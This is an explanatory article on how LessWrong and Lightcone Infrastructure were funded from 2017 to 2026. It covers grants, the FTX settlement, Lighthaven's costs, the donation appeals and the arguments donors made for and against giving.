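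That report is less positive about LessWrong. Eli Rose, who ran the survey, placed 80,000 Hours, CEA, local and university groups, and several authors, including Yudkowsky, in the group with the most robust impact. *Introduction & Takeaways* puts LessWrong in a "second tier", which did as well on some measures but worse on others. The two results are compatible, because LessWrong had less total influence than 80,000 Hours on some measures but was cheap to run.

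The dates are a more serious problem for judging the relaunch. Rose thought that most of the impacts in the survey had happened between 2015 and 2018, but the new site did not open until September 2017. If respondents were also thinking of the old LessWrong, and Open Philanthropy divided by the cost of the new one, the $46 figure is too favourable. The survey also missed people whom the community had put off entirely. Respondents gave negative answers about organisations and writing associated with the rationality community more often than about others.

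In 2023 Open Philanthropy asked about 350 people to choose their four most important influences from a list. 80,000 Hours received about 125 mentions, Yudkowsky's writing 45, the rest of LessWrong 40, and Lightcone's other work 15. This survey covered 2020 to early 2023, so it is better evidence about the new site. Lightcone Infrastructure divided the mentions by its estimates of spending and got 6.8 mentions per million dollars for itself and 6.4 for 80,000 Hours. It called this calculation an abuse of numbers, and Open Philanthropy's rounding to the nearest five mentions is large enough to reverse the order.

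In a comment that Lightcone Infrastructure reproduced in 2025, Rose later wrote that LessWrong and the Alignment Forum had been "strongly positive" for bringing people and knowledge into AI safety. He found the survey method broadly sensible but doubted that it captured harm well, and he thought it was reasonable to believe that the same discussions would have gone better on another platform. He also guessed, with little confidence, that returns to extra money diminish faster for LessWrong than for many other grantees, because users contribute most of its content. Even so, he thought that readers who shared Lightcone's goals and approach could reasonably consider Lightcone one of their best donation opportunities.

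### Influence and harm

Habryka expected most of the site's effect to come through a few powerful readers. In 2024 he wrote that ideas from LessWrong had clearly and heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies, which he listed as OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, DeepMind and xAI. He also quoted Matt Clifford, who helped organise the UK's AI safety summit. Clifford had been struck that people in China categorised AI risks much as a LessWrong post would, but said he did not know how much of the similarity was causal.

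If Habryka is right about the companies, the site had influence, but that influence may not have been beneficial, because the same leaders are building the systems that many LessWrong writers consider dangerous. In Lightcone Infrastructure's 2024 appeal, Habryka wrote that the negative effects of the whole social circle around LessWrong were, in expectation, comparable in size to the positive effects of the AI safety field, "with unclear overall sign". He also wrote that he believed Lightcone had substantially reduced the harm, and that he knew of no organisation that had done more per dollar over the previous five years to reduce the risk of human extinction or a similar catastrophe from AI.

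## Later funding: from a CFAR project to Lightcone Infrastructure, 2017 to 2026

CEA's $80,000 and the $10,000 from Eric Rogstad could not have paid two full-time workers for much more than a year. It is hard to establish who funded the project after that, because CFAR held the money and it is unclear how much of any general grant to CFAR reached LessWrong.

### The years under CFAR

One grant from this period clearly went to the website. In February or March 2018, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) gave CFAR $100,000 to develop LessWrong 2.0, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. BERI is a charity that supports work on threats to human survival, and much of its money came from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who became one of the main donors to AI safety. The EA Forum's entry *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* credits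 him with more than $7 million of the roughly $17 million BERI had received by July 2022.

Two other grants, both to CFAR for general support, are harder to interpret because LessWrong may have received a large share of them or none. Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality* records $1 million in January 2018, and *SFF-2019-Q4 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), lists another $150,000 in late 2019. SFF distributes money mainly from Tallinn. Its *SFF-2020-H1 S-process recommendations announcement* lists LessWrong by name among the recipients, in a round whose funders included Tallinn and Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur.

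The BERI grant, the one earmarked sum, was far too small to sustain the team. Habryka was hiring about one person a year, and by 2021 the lowest salary on offer was $150,000, more than the whole grant. The team must have received larger amounts, through CFAR's general funds or through gifts with no clear public record.

### A new name and a wider remit

In October 2021 the team renamed itself Lightcone Infrastructure. A light cone is the region of space and time that a signal from a given point can reach, and Habryka chose it as a symbol of how much of the universe humanity might one day fill with life. The team also changed its name because "the LessWrong team" had come to mean both the whole organization and one of its several groups, the one that ran the website, and staff were mixing up the two in meetings.

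By then the team had held a five-day retreat for 60 to 70 people working to prevent human extinction, and had opened a Bay Area office for like-minded organisations. Ruben Bloom took charge of LessWrong, another group worked on a physical campus, and Habryka became chief executive of the whole organisation.

The team had also built grantmaking software for Tallinn and SFF. In this system, called the S-Process, a changing group of "recommenders" estimate how much good each additional dollar would do at each organisation. The funders simulate entrusting their money to different recommenders, then settle the final amounts. Lightcone was therefore building tools for a fund that also paid it. SFF requires strict recusal as a safeguard, and in 2024 Lightcone estimated that recusal had prevented about half of the recommenders from recommending it. Habryka complained that this cut Lightcone's funding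 substantially. The recusals are also a sign of how closely Lightcone's staff and SFF's recommenders knew each other.

Lightcone offered salaries 30% below what a recruit could earn in industry. Some commenters thought this was a false economy for a movement that then had plenty of money. One argued that it gave people a reason to hide their commitment, since those who cared most about the work would be paid least. The reply was that someone who wants the result anyway can fairly charge less, as a landscaper might for planting a hedge along the edge of their own garden.

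### The large grants of 2022 and 2023

In September 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended $4.5 million over two years for Lightcone's general support, about 56 times CEA's award, and mentioned the offices and the LessWrong forum as examples of Lightcone's work. In 2023 it recommended another $2.96 million, also over two years. Of this, $2.59 million was for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects. The remaining $370,000 was an "exit grant", a last payment that gives an organisation time to adjust when a funder withdraws, for all of Lightcone's other work.

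Neither of Open Philanthropy's descriptions mentions the 2017 grant or its results. The second refers back only to the September 2022 support. No other later funder seems to have cited CEA's decision. The later grants paid for the same team and site as the first, but there is no evidence that CEA's decision persuaded anyone else to give.

The third large source was the FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of FTX, which went bankrupt in November 2022. A bankrupt company's estate can try to recover money the company gave away before it failed, and FTX's estate sued Lightcone. They settled for $1.7 million. According to Lightcone, this was about half of what the Future Fund had given it, and legal fees took another 15%. That implies about $3.4 million in grants and $500,000 in legal fees. Habryka wrote that the case took up most of his energy for a year.

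Tallinn and SFF's parent organisation provided the $1.7 million as an advance on future donations. Whenever SFF's process recommended a grant to Lightcone, Tallinn would pay half and keep the rest, until he had kept $1.29 million, so Lightcone would need $2.58 million in recommendations to clear the debt. Tallinn thought it fairer to reclaim less than the full sum, so about $400,000 of the advance was in effect a gift.

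### Why Open Philanthropy stopped

Most of the money for the grants Open Philanthropy recommended in this area came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. By late 2024 Good Ventures would no longer accept recommendations to fund Lightcone. Habryka attributed this to Moskovitz's concern for his reputation. Habryka understood the rule to exclude any organisation that did even a little "rationality community building", however good the case for its other work.

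Habryka also wrote that none of Lightcone's funders had lowered their opinion of its cost-effectiveness. Eli Rose, who had worked on several of the grants, was less certain. In a comment that Lightcone Infrastructure reprinted, he wrote that Good Ventures had left the field before Open Philanthropy decided whether to continue, and that he was not sure what it would have decided. The exit grant also shows that Open Philanthropy was already withdrawing from Lightcone's work outside LessWrong and new projects in 2023. It is fair to say that the donor's preferences ended the funding of LessWrong, but Lightcone's other activities might have lost support anyway.

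Lightcone's spending fell during 2023 from about $8 million a year to about $3 million. Some of that fall may reflect the end of a large building project. McCaleb and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, each gave $1 million that year, and Scott Alexander gave $100,000.

Lightcone also became independent of CFAR. In an application on Manifund, a website where projects publicly ask for money, Habryka described a new charity that he would run, with many of the same staff. The application sought $1 million and raised $82,005, almost the same as the dollar value of CEA's award.

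### What Lighthaven costs

The building project was Lighthaven, a former hotel in Berkeley that Lightcone bought for $16.5 million and renovated for about $6 million. Lightcone rents the campus out for conferences and training programmes. Habryka never planned for Lighthaven to break even, partly because FTX had encouraged Lightcone to expand aggressively. FTX gave no money directly towards Lighthaven.

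Demand was higher than Habryka expected, but so were the costs. Lightcone Infrastructure and its 2025 appeal give these figures, in which the costs include $1 million a year in mortgage interest:

| Year | Costs | Revenue | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, projected | $1.8 million | $1.0 million | $0.8 million |
| 2024, actual | $2.6 million | $1.8 million | $0.8 million |
| 2025, projected | $2.6 million | $2.6 million | None |
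| 2025, actual | $3.6 million | $3.2 million | $0.4 million |

About $300,000 of the 2025 costs was property tax, which Lightcone would get back if its application for an exemption succeeded. Lightcone was also about to lose its largest client. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, had brought in about $1.2 million that year but was moving to its own premises. Almost all the other clients paid more per day than MATS, and Habryka still expected revenue to grow by $100,000 to $200,000 in 2026, less than he had earlier expected.

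On an anonymous forum, CinnasVerses criticized the mortgage, objecting that donors to Lightcone are really paying the lender, Slimrock, which would keep the renovated property if Lightcone could not pay. The critic connects Slimrock with Tallinn. If that is right, Tallinn both gives to Lightcone and earns interest from it, which donors might reasonably want to know. The critic also called the loan Lightcone's largest expense, but in the late 2024 budget, core salaries were $1.4 million and interest was $1 million.

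### What LessWrong costs

LessWrong costs less, but outsiders can't tell exactly how much less because the same people work on all of Lightcone's projects. In late 2024 Habryka expected about 65% of the core staff's time to go to LessWrong in the coming year. That share of their salaries is $910,000, and hosting and software subscriptions add $120,000, for a total of just over $1 million. Some of the $330,000 for software and accounting staff probably belongs in that total too. The budget on Manifund lists $1.4 million for LessWrong and related online work. At the lower figure, CEA's $80,000 would have run the site for about four weeks.

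Advertising could not replace donations. At the usual rate of about $2 per thousand views, LessWrong's 20 million annual views would earn around $40,000.

In 2025 LessWrong and Lightcone's other projects used about $1.7 million of donations. The other projects included websites for *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, and for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Lightcone received about $100,000 for the *AI 2027* work, less than the staff time had cost. Rewriting LessWrong's underlying code took eight months of staff time, and some of the team doubted that it was worth it.

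### The appeals to individual donors

In late 2024 Lightcone had about $200,000 in the bank and asked the public for $3 million. The target was high because Lightcone had postponed an interest payment and had to make two within a year. It raised just over $2 million. Habryka had planned to borrow against a neighbouring property if necessary, but grants from SFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund in mid-2025 covered the missing payment. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Lightcone Infrastructure* gives SFF's 2025 grant as $1,311,000, but an automated check on the same record mentions about $661,000, so the figure may be unreliable. The smaller amount is about half the larger one, which could reflect Tallinn's deductions.

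The EA Infrastructure Fund, part of EA Funds, was a new source of money for Lightcone. In late 2024 Habryka had written that Lightcone had never applied there. He was a manager of a sister fund, the Long-Term Future Fund, and thought applying to either would create too difficult a conflict of interest. Lightcone confirmed the grant in its 2025 appeal. Habryka did not expect another, because the fund was becoming part of CEA and he thought its new leaders would worry more about being associated with Lightcone.

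Donations in 2025 almost exactly matched Lightcone's net spending of $3.1 million, which consisted of the $1.7 million for LessWrong and other projects, Lighthaven's $400,000 shortfall and the $1 million in postponed interest. Including the interest, Lighthaven accounted for about 45% of the total, although Lightcone describes it as roughly breaking even.

For 2026, Lightcone needed about $2 million to continue as before and hoped for $3 million. Habryka wrote that, with less than $1.4 million, he expected to close the organisation, sell Lighthaven and find a home for LessWrong's content. SFF offered to add 12.5% to donations, up to $325,000. Lightcone had applied for a rate of 25%, but Tallinn was still keeping half to recover his advance.

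One donor gave $100,000, largely out of respect for Habryka's thinking and judgment (*My 2025 donations so far*). By June 2026, Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* showed $1,457,155 in donations, only $57,155 above the point at which Habryka had expected to shut down. The true total was probably higher, because that figure counts only gifts made through one website, and Lightcone invited large cryptocurrency donors to arrange their gifts directly.

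Lightcone survived, and by November 2026 it had completed the first round of Lightcone Commons, a grantmaking platform based on its work for SFF. Donors who want to support the same project split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving in that round. They pay fees of 3% to Lightcone and 2% to the evaluators. Lightcone would have to distribute about $67 million a year to earn $2 million from its share. On 1 December, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made the platform a focus of his advice to donors in *Giving Tuesday* (2026). He had earlier named Lightcone as his top choice for donations, while disclosing that he sat on CFAR's board and had long known everyone involved.

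### Arguments about donating to Lightcone

Habryka estimates Lighthaven's value from what event organisers would pay. Lightcone asked organisations it knew well for the most they would pay to hold an event there, estimated its own extra cost, and charged the midpoint. The organisers' maximum averaged about twice the extra cost. If an event costs Lightcone $100, it is worth $200 to the organiser, who pays $150, so the value is about 1.33 times the revenue. Lightcone projected $3.1 million in event revenue for 2025, which implies a value of $4.1 million, more than the $3.6 million the venue cost. The method assumes that events are worth what their organisers would pay. Organisers also had a reason to understate their maximum, because a higher answer meant a higher price, which could make the estimate too low.

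Mikhail Samin, a former donor, argued against donating to Lightcone. He cited a talk that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave at a Lighthaven event, and reported that Habryka was willing to rent the venue to AI companies for recruiting, perhaps at a higher price. Some donors had thought they were funding a venue meant to reduce the danger from such companies. Lighthaven needs paying clients, and donors have to cover more whenever it turns one away, but people who give because they fear advanced AI have good reason to ask who the clients are. Samin also accused Habryka of putting personal conflicts above shared goals, citing a private dispute that outsiders cannot assess.

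Samin's other main objection was that LessWrong could run on much less money. Habryka had already answered a similar doubt in 2024, when a reader worried that new features were making the site worse. He predicted that LessWrong would die within three or four years if development slowed sharply, because the old site had declined despite having moderators and someone fixing its bugs. The old site had also been slow to adapt to mobile phones, and he expected chatbots to require a similar change. The reader became significantly more optimistic about paying for development. The old site's history only partly supports Habryka, since its best writers left for reasons mostly unrelated to software.

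Another commenter on the 2024 appeal thought that paying six people an average of about $230,000 each was too much for an organisation in danger of closing, and suggested halving their pay. Habryka replied that salaries had already been about half their normal level for six to eight months. He had given up his own entirely and donated about $300,000 to Lightcone. He did not think the team could continue on those terms for long.

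Some people accept that Lightcone does good work but prefer to give elsewhere. One critic would have supported Lighthaven alone, because they thought LessWrong might be drawing writers away from independent blogs and encouraging groupthink. Another used invented numbers to illustrate the case for funding AI policy. In this example, there are ten kinds of AI safety work, each worth 1 point, and Lightcone makes all of them 20% better. That makes Lightcone worth 2 points, twice as much as an average safety project, but a good policy organisation worth 5 points would be the better choice.
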